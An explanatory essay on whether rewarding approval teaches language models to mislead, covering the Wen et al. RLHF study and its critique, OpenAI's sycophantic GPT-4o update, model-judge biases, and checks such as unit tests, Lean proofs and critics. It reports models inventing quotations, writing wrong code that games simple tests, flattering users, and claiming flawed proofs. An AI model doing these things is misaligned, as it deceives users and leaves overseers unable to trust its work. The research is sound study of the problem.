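The researchers used three training set-ups, two for the stories and one for the programs. One reward model for the stories was trained on question-answering data of the same kind, and the other on about 39,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type in a request and vote for one of two models' replies. For the programs, the reward was the rule based on the two simplest tests.

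People's approval of the outputs rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points in the three set-ups, but correctness improved little. The false positive rate rose in all three.

| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories | Reward model for general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
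| Programs | The two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

About half of the answers about stories were wrong, so a 24-point rise in the false positive rate would add about 12 points to overall approval even if approval of correct answers stayed the same. A developer would have seen an improvement of roughly that size, and anyone who looked only at approval could have concluded that training had made the model noticeably better at the task.

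Overall error rates also rose, for 71% and 76% of the judges in the two story set-ups and for 90% in the programming one. This suggests that the higher false positive rate wasn't just the result of judges becoming more willing to accept everything, since they would then have accepted more correct answers too, offsetting some of the added errors. The programming result is statistically the weakest of the three, with a p-value of 0.049 and only ten judges.

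The judges put at least as much effort into evaluating the model's outputs after it was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the stories in both cases. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on the ground truth, rewarding answers only when they were correct and programs only when they passed every test. This raised correctness, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the flawed rewards. So whether reinforcement learning makes models misleading seems to depend on what it rewards. On the story questions, people often said they were unsure about the answers of the model trained this way, because it had been rewarded for choosing the right option and not for explaining the choice well.

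### How the trained models misled people

Both versions of the story model invented evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing. One question was about the effect of open-access publishing on publishers' funds. The trained model backed a wrong answer with made-up quotations that included named researchers and figures for the gain to the economy. The judge agreed, and cited the statistics as a reason. In other cases the model quoted real passages that did not support its answer.

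The trained model's arguments were also more consistent. The original model sometimes started by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which gave the error away. After training, it more often stuck to one answer and relied on a subtler mistake about cause and effect. A wrong answer is harder to reject when its argument is coherent than when it contradicts itself, and people under time pressure may judge the argument by its coherence instead of checking the story.

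In programming, the trained model wrote incorrect code that passed the tests the judges wrote. One program passed all four of a judge's tests, and the judge was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The model had never seen the judge's tests, but training had rewarded it for passing simple tests.

The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions. In one comparison, the original model's program passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests, but it was clear enough that the judge spotted a missing condition by reading it. The trained model's program passed only 32.6%. The judge couldn't follow it, so they wrote three tests of their own and accepted the program when it passed them all.

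One method for detecting misbehaviour looks for signs of it in a model's internal activity. It works well on "sleeper agents", models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave in certain circumstances, but it did little better than guessing at detecting these errors in the programs written by Wen and colleagues' model. A method that detects deliberately planted misbehaviour may therefore miss errors that a model has learned to make convincing.

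### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll originally wanted to build on the experiment, but they report serious problems with it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, first posted in December 2025. When they reran the story task with the general reward model, the reward again rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions. Even the starting model that Wen and colleagues had released chose B 88.5% of the time.

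The explanation was probably that the model couldn't see most of the story. The training code kept only the first 482 tokens, or word fragments, of each one. Chandna and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one contained enough information to settle the question. It judged that 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples did not. (GPT-4o isn't a perfect judge of this, but it answered well over 90% of the questions correctly from the full text.)

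The reward models had even less information. Their input included the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but none of the story, so they could not distinguish a real quotation from an invented one.

Each of these problems makes the other more damaging. The model could usually only guess, but the task still required it to choose an answer and defend it. The reward model couldn't penalise a wrong guess, so it could only score the argument on how good it sounded. Learning to sound convincing was therefore almost the only way for the model to improve its score.

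Chandna and colleagues then repaired the set-up that used the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, which meant replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1. They also had the model write its reasoning before giving its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

To find out how much the missing text mattered, they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain to 72% depended on having the full story.

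Chandna and colleagues also claim that "reward hacking" had already disappeared in this last run, meaning that accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. However, a model could meet that standard if its accuracy stayed at chance while its arguments became more convincing, which is roughly what worried Wen and colleagues. The result is also hard to reconcile with their claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking. If it had been, reintroducing that problem should have brought the reward hacking back. The change of model or prompts must have made some difference, but Chandna and colleagues did not test the two separately.

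The repair covers only part of the original study. Chandna and colleagues had limited computing power, and each run took about three days on eight high-end processors. They did not repair the set-up with the task-specific reward model, though that reward model had also been given no access to the story. More importantly, they did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often people would accept the repaired model's wrong answers.

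Chandna and colleagues found milder problems in the programming task. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the model to write dense, hard-to-read code. They wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result, but they thought it needed more analysis.

They accept that optimising for human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead people. But they argue that this experiment shows little about how far ordinary RLHF leads models to do so, and that it probably exaggerates the effect.

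### The reply, and what survives

The forum version of the critique includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They describe the experiment as a "model organism", an artificial case created to study a problem, and say that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They had not prompted the model to deceive anyone, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. They argue that if every imperfect reward counted as an intentional attempt to produce misbehaviour, training on human preferences would count too.

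They also defend the missing text as realistic. A person with little time cannot check a long document, so a reward model that doesn't see the document is a reasonable stand-in for that person. The biggest AI companies may be able to afford to train on long texts, but many others shorten them.

The researchers seem right that the misleading arguments were unintended. They chose a reward that could not detect false claims about a story, and these arguments followed though nobody had asked for them. They concede that intention is a matter of degree and that people might reasonably draw the line elsewhere.

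The defence of the missing text is weaker. A hurried person can still look up a suspicious quotation, which the reward model could not do. Wen and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which judges could not read the whole story, but Chandna and colleagues note that those judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations or a second model arguing the other side. A rater's lack of time also does not justify hiding the story from the model that has to answer the question. The original paper described its pipeline as standard and did not mention that most of the questions were unanswerable.

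Nobody has challenged the finding that these judges accepted more wrong outputs after training. The judges could read the story and the reward models could not, so the arguments also persuaded people who had more information than the reward models used in training. This is good evidence that training can make a model's errors more convincing to people when the reward does not track correctness.

The story-task result is much weaker evidence about what ordinary RLHF does. The task was close to a worst case, because the model usually couldn't find the answer and the reward model could never check it. Under the argument from approval, trouble should be worst on such questions. The repaired run is consistent with that, since accuracy improved once the model could find the answer and the reward model could check it. How much to worry therefore depends on how many real tasks resemble the broken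 version. Reading comprehension tasks need not resemble it, but some questions at the edge of what models can do might.

The programming result has fewer known problems, and its reward was realistically flawed because it imitated the raters' own habits. But that reward came from an automatic rule rather than human approval, and the weaknesses of tests as rewards are a separate subject.

The model was still wrong 28% of the time in the repaired run, and those errors could have become more convincing even as they became less common. If people accepted 70% of them, as they did after training in the original experiment, they would accept a wrong answer on about 20% of all questions. Before training, about half of the answers were wrong and people accepted roughly 47% of those, or about 24% of all questions. On these assumptions, training would leave people with slightly fewer false beliefs overall,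 but each wrong answer would be much harder to catch. Testing this would require repeating the human study with the repaired pipeline.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

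OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company also says that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable replies.

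An invented example shows how a modest change in weights could do this. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 1 point higher than a flattering one, and the signal from users scores the flattering one 1.5 points higher. If the main signal has 70% of the weight, the candid reply wins by 0.25 points. At 55%, the flattering reply wins by about 0.13. Neither signal has changed, but training now pushes the model the other way. (OpenAI has not published the real weights, or said exactly what the main signal consists of.)

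OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automatic evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable evaluations and A/B test, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

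The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied on the same kind of judgement as the new reward. If users tend to like being agreed with, a model trained partly on their approval will become more agreeable, and this will look like an improvement in a test of whether users like the model. The testers could notice the problem because they asked whether the model behaved as OpenAI wanted, not only whether people enjoyed talking to it.

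The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI later promised to test models for sycophancy before releasing them and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to delay a release.

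The episode is more realistic than the experiment by Wen and colleagues, but less controlled. It involved a real product that hundreds of millions of people used, and nobody set out to create the problem. But OpenAI changed several things at once, has not published a comparison that isolates the new signal, and calls its own explanation an early assessment. The harm it describes is mostly excessive validation, and it gives no figures on whether users came to accept more false claims. So the episode is fairly good evidence that rewarding approval can push a deployed model in a direction its developers did not want, but weaker evidence that the model learned to argue convincingly for falsehoods.

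### Users and hired raters

The feedback in the GPT-4o case came from users judging replies written to them. Much of the argument about RLHF concerns hired raters, who often judge replies written to somebody else and have different reasons to make mistakes. Because of this difference, Chandna and colleagues accept that user feedback has already led production systems to mislead people, but say this is not good evidence about training on feedback from hired raters.

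A user who asks whether to confront her boss has usually half made up her mind, and she may feel better if the reply agrees with her. A hired rater who reads the same exchange isn't facing that decision. The developer can also tell the rater to penalise flattery, and can check her work. Research on motivated reasoning suggests that the user would be more biased. *From Preference Data to Personalization* cites a second 2026 paper by Cheng and colleagues, which found that people can prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their relationships with others. If so, developers who train on user feedback have reason to be careful even when their users are sincere.

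The form of the feedback also matters. A thumbs-up rates a single reply, so it is affected by how readily the user approves of replies in general, a tendency that mostly cancels out when users compare replies. Users also choose when to press the button, and those who do may not be typical.

But users can find out some things that raters don't know. Someone who asked for a program can run it on her own data, and someone who asked for directions learns whether they lead to the right place. A user could therefore be a better judge than a rater with ten minutes, but she loses most of this advantage if she gives a thumbs-up before trying the answer. That is one reason to take longer-term satisfaction into account, as OpenAI said it would after the episode, though people can stay satisfied with wrong advice if they never find out it was wrong.

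User feedback is probably worse on personal questions, where people want a particular answer, and could be better on practical ones, where they soon learn whether the answer worked. Hired raters have little personal stake in the answers, but they can still mistake confidence for accuracy, as the workers in the study by Hosking and colleagues did.

The line between the two kinds of feedback is also less clear in practice. People on Chatbot Arena vote on replies to their own requests, as ChatGPT's users do, but they vote by comparing replies, and researchers often use their votes as general preference data. One of the two reward models in the story experiment was trained on such votes. To test Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about people who rate answers to their own questions, researchers could show the same pairs of replies to the people who asked the questions and to strangers, then compare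 how often each group preferred the reply that agreed with a mistake.

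## Replacing the human judge with models or automatic checks

Users and hired raters make mistakes that training can amplify, so developers have looked for other ways to score a model's outputs. They can ask another model to judge the outputs or use an automatic check, such as running a program. Models can judge almost anything, but they may share people's weaknesses. Persuasion doesn't affect automatic checks, though many questions can't be checked automatically.

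### Judging by written principles

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) described an early and influential way to train on a model's judgements. The researchers, at Anthropic, wanted a harmless assistant without having people label harmful outputs. RLHF typically used tens of thousands of human labels, and they replaced the ones about harm with roughly ten principles in ordinary English.

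Their training has two stages. In the first, an assistant trained only to be helpful answers a harmful request. For example, a user asks how to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. The developers then tell it to criticise its reply according to one of the principles and rewrite it. It criticises the advice for invading the neighbour's privacy and rewrites the reply as a warning. After several rounds, the developers train a model on the rewritten replies.

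In the second stage, this model writes two replies to each request, and a judging model answers a multiple-choice question about which reply better fits a principle. These answers replace human raters' comparisons. The developers fit a reward model to the answers and use it to train the model that writes the replies, as in RLHF.

When a judge follows written principles, developers can correct a known error by rewriting a principle, which is much quicker than collecting new labels. One such error arose in Anthropic's earlier work, where raters rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests and the assistant learned to dodge controversial questions. However, developers can't write a principle against an error they haven't noticed, and telling a judge to prefer the accurate answer doesn't help it work out which answer is accurate.

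A model used as a judge can still pick up human errors. It learned from human writing, which contains many popular misconceptions, and developers have often trained it on human approval as well. Bai and colleagues stopped using human labels for harm, but they began with an assistant trained with RLHF to be helpful, and their final reward model still used human labels for helpfulness. They also relied on crowdworkers to decide whether the method had worked.

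Replacing many human raters with one model also loses some of the benefit of having many raters. People have different blind spots, so some of their errors cancel out, but repeated verdicts from one model all share the same blind spots. Using several models may not help much. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites work by Rao and Callison-Burch, which found that in the cases where one judging model was most confidently wrong, about 96% of language models' verdicts repeated its mistake.

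A model can read a whole story in seconds and doesn't get tired, so it may make fewer mistakes than a hurried rater. In 2022, Bai and colleagues tested models on 438 comparisons designed to assess judgements of helpfulness, honesty and harm. They found that their larger models were starting to rival reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, and models have improved a great deal since then. But fewer mistakes are reassuring only if training can't exploit the ones that remain.

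### How reasoning persuades a model

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested how easily a plausible argument gets a model to change its answer. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions on subjects including logic, medicine and common sense. When another model had reached a different answer, they presented that answer to the first model as an objection and asked it to choose again. The first model had been right in roughly half of these cases, and the objection was right in the rest.

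Some objections included all of the other model's reasoning, some about half of it, and some only its answer. The table shows how often the models switched to the answer in the objection.

| What the objection contained | Switched from a correct answer | Switched from a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| About half of the reasoning | 34.3% | 51.9% |
| Only the answer | 16.4% | 31.7% |

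The models gave up correct answers less readily than wrong ones, so they weren't just giving in. But adding the reasoning made wrong objections much more persuasive as well as right ones. If we treat the two columns as acceptance rates for wrong and right objections, d′ is about 0.50 when the models saw only the answer and 0.54 when they saw the full reasoning. The reasoning seems to have made the models far more lenient while barely improving their discrimination. (This is a rough comparison, because it averages over eight quite different models, and a model may stick to a correct answer because it was more confident in it to begin with.)

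An objection's phrasing could matter more than its reasoning. When the objection was just a casual assertion, such as "The answer should be C", the models adopted it 84.5% of the time and abandoned 75.7% of their correct answers.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem for training, because a model judge usually compares two answers and doesn't have a user contradicting it. When Kim and Khashabi showed models both answers side by side and asked which was more accurate, the models gave up about 31% of their correct answers and 56% of their wrong ones. They made fewer bad switches than when a user contradicted them, but also fewer good ones. Models varied widely in the side-by-side comparison, with GPT-4.1 giving up 13% of its correct answers and the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano giving up 56%.

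Better models may therefore be harder to fool, and all eight of these are now old. But the wrong arguments in this experiment were ordinary mistakes, written by models that had not been trained to persuade a judge. Using a judge's verdicts as the reward trains a model to do that.

### Belief, length and formatting

Like people, models tend to judge an argument partly by whether its conclusion is believable. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) classified syllogisms by whether they were valid and whether their conclusions were believable. Most of the models did better when a valid syllogism had a believable conclusion or an invalid one had an unbelievable conclusion. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) studied the same confusion in models' internal representations.

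*BIS Reasoning 1.0* (2025), which presents a set of Japanese syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions, suggests that fine-tuning on human preferences may reinforce belief bias. That is plausible, but a model could also learn the bias from text alone, because writers rarely spell out valid arguments for absurd conclusions. Testing the same model before and after this fine-tuning would help separate the two explanations.

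Model judges also respond to features that have little to do with content. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested twelve biases and found that even strong judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were highly susceptible to several. Older model judges often favoured an answer because of where it appeared in the prompt, though the more recent *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found that this bias has almost disappeared from the judges of 2026. But all five of the 2026 language models still showed a bias related to length, and appeals to authority and changes in emotional tone also affected them. Some changes in tone altered nearly every judge's verdict, while others altered almost none. These errors are systematic across models, so a panel of judges would make them too.

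Position bias may have been the easiest bias to fix because it is easy to detect. A developer can swap the two answers, and if the verdict changes, it was wrong in at least one order. Length bias is harder to detect because a longer answer is sometimes better.

A model judge can also exaggerate a mild human preference. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers in plain prose with versions that used markdown, the formatting that produces headings and bullet points. Human annotators preferred the markdown version 57% of the time, while four of the five model judges preferred it between 73% and 97% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these rates imply a score advantage for markdown of about 0.28 for the humans and between 1.0 and 3.5 for the four models. Training on those models' judgments would therefore push towards markdown several times as hard as training on the human ones. The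 human figure is very uncertain, however, because it comes from only two annotators and 30 pairs of answers.

These biases don't appear everywhere. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) found only weak correlations, of at most 0.15, between an answer's length and its score from a model judge. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of models trained for the task, but the extra length did not raise their scores. Style may matter less when a question is specialised and has a fairly definite answer.

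### Rewards that rhetoric cannot change

An automatic check replaces the judge's opinion with a procedure. Three common ones are the unit test, the proof checker and the resolved forecast.

A unit test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose a model has to write a program that takes the total price of a bat and a ball and the difference between their prices, both in cents, and returns the price of the ball. The test runs the program on 110 and 100 and checks that it returns 5. A program that subtracts the difference from the total returns 10, so it fails the test and the model gets no reward. Adding a persuasive comment that defends subtraction wouldn't change the result, because the computer ignores comments.

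A proof checker does something similar for mathematics. The best known is Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. Someone first writes the theorem as a formal statement, for example that if bat + ball = 110 and bat = ball + 100, then ball = 5. The model then writes a proof, and Lean checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A proof that the ball costs 10 cents would fail because no series of permitted steps leads to that conclusion. Lean lets authors leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a proof, or add their own assumptions, so a developer who uses the result of Lean's check as a reward has to forbid both.

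For a forecast, the check is what eventually happens. The model states a probability p that some event will occur by a certain date, and later receives a score. One standard choice is the Brier score, which here gives a reward of

−(p − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance of the event is q, the average reward is

−(p − q)² − q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the model does best by setting p equal to q. If the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an average loss of 0.21, and a forecast of 95% has an average loss of about 0.27. A rater might well have preferred the more confident forecast.

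A bad forecast can earn a high reward by luck on a single question, but this random error averages out over many questions. The main drawback is delay, because a forecast about next year can't produce a reward until next year. The reward also covers only the probability, so the model isn't penalized for attaching a bad argument to a good forecast.

### Proofs that look right

Mathematics shows how much difference a check can make, because people can read the same proof that a machine verifies. In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) gave GPT-5 five problems, meant to be simple but new, in combinatorial optimisation, the study of finding the best choice among a huge number of possibilities. GPT-5 produced nearly correct solutions to three of them, one of which refuted the researchers' conjecture. It failed on a fourth, which required combining results from two papers. On the fifth, it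 proposed the algorithm the researchers had in mind, but its analysis was wrong.

A reader might give a nearly correct proof the benefit of the doubt, but Lean would reject it until someone repaired it. Even professionals misjudge such proofs. In February 2026, OpenAI published its attempts at ten research-level problems from the First Proof challenge. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it had first thought its proof for the second problem was probably correct, but had concluded from the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis that it was wrong.

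One partial remedy is to reward admitting failure more than bluffing. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), which tests models on randomly sampled conjectures, uses a prompt stating that a claimed proof with a gap is far worse than an honest "unresolved". Suppose a training reward did the same by giving 1 for a correct proof, −4 for a flawed one and 0 for "unresolved". To maximize its reward, a model should then claim a proof only if its chance of being right is above 80%. But this depends on the grader catching flaws. If the grader mistakes half of the flawed proofs for correct ones, the threshold falls to 60%, and if it misses every flaw, the model should always claim success.

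In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, largely the work of an unreleased model, and withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results.

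Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried about the majority that had no Lean version.

Human readers can't quickly check the proofs that automatic checks don't cover. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field and thought only seven were relevant, and that only one had a formal verification. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a colleague who found the paper on one of his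 favourite problems unintelligible. The writer also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about a prominent result and got the reply that it was "a serious hallucination". The article doesn't establish whether that reply was correct. If it was wrong, a model judge would have penalized a correct proof that it couldn't follow.

### What formal checking leaves open

A proof that passes Lean is extremely good evidence for the formal statement. But someone has to write that statement, and it may not mean what they intended. Suppose that in the bat-and-ball problem someone translates "the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball" as bat = 100. Lean will then accept a proof that the ball costs 10 cents. The error that fools many people is now in the translation, which Lean can't check.

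*OEIS Open* (2026) presents a benchmark of open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, written as formal statements. It says that at least some of the statements are probably mistranslated, and that those are likely to be easier to settle. Mistranslated statements would then be overrepresented among a model's successes. For example, if 5% of the statements were mistranslated and a model settled 60% of those but only 10% of the correct ones, 24% of its successes would be on mistranslated statements.

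The available evidence is more encouraging than this invented example. A person reviewed all 44 conjectures that an earlier system had resolved and found no mistranslations. If the reviewer would have caught every mistake, the true rate of mistranslation is unlikely to be above about 7%.

A valid formal proof can also fail to support the written proof that comes with it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a simple example, using the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The researchers gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a version in Lean. At x = 0 this product is −1, whereas the original expression is 1. ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a proof that Lean accepted, but the written proof it had been given was still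 wrong.

They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that the equations can break down in a finite time, and released Lean code with its paper. In one step, the paper claims to control a certain function using four additional derivatives, but the closest result in the Lean code needs five, which makes it weaker. In another step, the paper and the code have different bounds and prove them by different methods.

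Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a different solution from the one in the paper. OpenAI said that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch therefore probably doesn't cast doubt on the theorem, but it affects mathematicians who want to reuse the intermediate steps, because those steps remain unchecked as the paper states them.

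Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. No computer program can solve the halting problem in every case. Their claim is about a procedure that would work for every text, so a mathematician can still check that one particular theorem has the right formal statement.

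Checking that a theorem is the one wanted is usually far easier than checking its proof, since a theorem may take a few lines and its proof hundreds of pages. OpenAI has said that a model proved a result about Yang-Mills theory, part of the foundations of physics, in 1,147 pages. Hindustan Times reports that five physicists are deciding what to do with the proof and want to be convinced it is correct before they release it. A Lean version would let them rely much less on their own reading, but they would still have to decide whether it proved the theorem they wanted.

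### Tests that miss errors

Unit tests are weaker than proof checkers because they cover only the inputs somebody thought of. If the tester of the bat-and-ball program had chosen a total of 110 and a difference of 110, the correct price of the ball would be 0, and the program that just subtracts would pass because it also returns 0. A test can also reject correct work. If the instructions don't specify units, a program might return 0.05, the price in dollars, and fail a test that checks for 5, the price in cents.

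A model can exploit a test without any special insight into it. It could write a program that returns 5 for the test's inputs, 110 and 100, and something useless for any others. Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing two simple tests, and it exploited them less blatantly than this.

How much this matters depends on whether the model can also solve the problem properly. Suppose that 60% of its programs are correct, 1% are wrong but pass the tests, and the rest fail. Passing programs all earn the same reward, so training makes them more common without changing the ratio of 60 correct programs to each wrong one that passes. Errors will make up about 1.6% of passing programs, however much developers train the model. But if raters prefer a plausible error to the correct answer, the error can eventually replace it.

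On a harder problem, perhaps only 0.1% of the programs are correct, while 1% are wrong but still pass. Strong training would then produce a wrong program about 91% of the time. If the tests also reject correct solutions, wrong programs that pass score higher than those solutions, and training pushes towards them as it would with mistaken raters. Developers can reduce these problems by adding tests, which helped in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, and by hiding the tests from the model.

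Many questions have no test. An essay on the causes of a war can't be run like code to see whether it is correct, and career advice may take years to prove right or wrong. Even in mathematics, where formal proof is possible in principle, 58% of the main results in OpenAI's release had no formal version in Lean. For questions about what research to pursue, it is often unclear what a test would measure.

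### Whether the skill carries over

Automatic checks would be much more useful if the skills they teach carried over to questions that have no such check. A model trained on proofs might learn to notice when a step doesn't follow, which it could then do in a legal argument, or it might learn only how to satisfy a proof checker.

The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports an encouraging case in which an OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without running code or using mathematical software, and three former Olympiad medallists graded them. OpenAI said it had built a general-purpose model and had not trained it specifically for the Olympiad. One of its researchers said the same reinforcement learning system had helped to train an agent and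 a model for programming contests.

This suggests that reasoning can improve well beyond problems with a single answer that can be checked. But OpenAI hasn't published what it rewarded in training. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes the work as applying reinforcement learning to hard-to-verify tasks. If the training rewarded written proofs directly, the success would show that developers had found a way to grade proofs, but it would be little evidence of transfer. Experts can also agree on whether a proof works, which they often can't do with a political argument.

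The writing in the October manuscripts provides some evidence on the other side. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop, according to Infobae, and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at were better at citing other people's work. A model can evidently become very good at finding proofs and still write unreliable explanations. The model that Wen and colleagues rewarded for correct answers about stories had a similar weakness.

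The biases of model judges also suggest that skill at checkable tasks transfers only partly to judging. Developers have trained recent models heavily on mathematics and code, yet the 2026 judges still favoured some answers because of their length or tone. If skill at checkable tasks made a model a generally careful judge, these biases should have become rare, as position bias has. This evidence is indirect, because none of these studies compared judges that differed only in their amount of training on checkable tasks.

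Researchers could make this comparison by training one copy of a model only on problems with automatic checks, leaving a second copy without that training, and testing both as judges of arguments about law or medicine. The test questions would have known answers that were not used in training. A higher d′ in the trained copy would be evidence of transfer. If that copy only became better at persuading people, its errors would be harder to catch.

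Developers also rarely train models only on checkable tasks. If they go on to train a model on approval, the skill it learned from proofs may help it find the right answer or build a more coherent case for a wrong one. On questions where the rater can't tell the difference, the reward doesn't favour the right answer.

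## Helping the human judge with critics and debate

A rater who cannot find the error in an answer may still recognise it when somebody points it out. For example, someone who has accepted 10 cents as the price of the ball may change her mind when somebody suggests adding up the two prices, a sum she could already do but had no reason to try. Several methods use models to give the judge this kind of help. Because a person still decides what to reward, these methods could work on questions that have no automatic check, but only if that person responds sensibly to the help.

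### Critics that point out flaws

The simplest kind of help is a model that writes criticisms. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained such models for *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They first trained a model to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. People then wrote criticisms of its summaries, and the researchers trained a new model both to summarise and to criticise summaries.

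In one example, a passage describes a quiet king who does all the work himself, and a summary of it places the story in a medieval kingdom. The criticism is that the summary should mention the video game setting. A reader can check this in seconds, because the passage ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve".

People found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could see a model's criticisms. The criticisms also helped them find the planted flaw 50% more often in summaries that people had written to be misleading.

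Most of the flaws that assisted readers reported came from the model. For every 10 flaws that unassisted readers found, assisted readers reported about 15, of which roughly 10 came from the model and 5 were their own. Perhaps the model showed them flaws they would have found anyway. But they may also have searched less, which would be a problem when the model misses a flaw.

Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms of their own answers, even though those answers were harder to criticise. However, when Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could explain the flaw, the results suggested that even large models could detect problems that they did not put into words. A critic that detects an error but can't explain it is of little use to a rater.

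A critic can also be wrong. If developers reward it for criticisms that people find convincing, it may learn to write plausible objections to correct answers, for the same reasons other models learn to write plausible errors. Saunders and colleagues trained their critics to imitate criticisms that people had written, so their results don't show what a critic trained on human approval would do.

Raters can also trust a helper too much. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about an AI fact-checking assistant at Google DeepMind, Bridgers (2024) explained how a gain in overall accuracy can hide this. Suppose raters are right 70% of the time on their own and the assistant is right 80% of the time. With its help, raters reach 90% accuracy on the answers it gets right but fall to 30% on the ones it gets wrong. Their overall accuracy rises to 78%, but they do much worse on the assistant's mistakes than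 they would have alone. They would have scored 80% by always agreeing with it.

A judge can reach a correct verdict for the wrong reason. For example, a critic might persuade her to reject a faulty program by describing a bug that isn't there. An experiment that counts only verdicts would record this as a success, but a judge who relies on such false criticisms will probably do worse on harder problems. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, with experts' notes on where the flawed ones go wrong. Researchers can use these notes to test whether a judge found the actual error.

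### Explanations written to be checked

A critic comments on an answer that another model has written. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) instead trained the model that writes the answer to explain it so that a weaker judge can check it, a quality they call legibility. Their method is a version of the prover-verifier game, in which a powerful but untrusted "prover" must convince a weaker, trusted "verifier".

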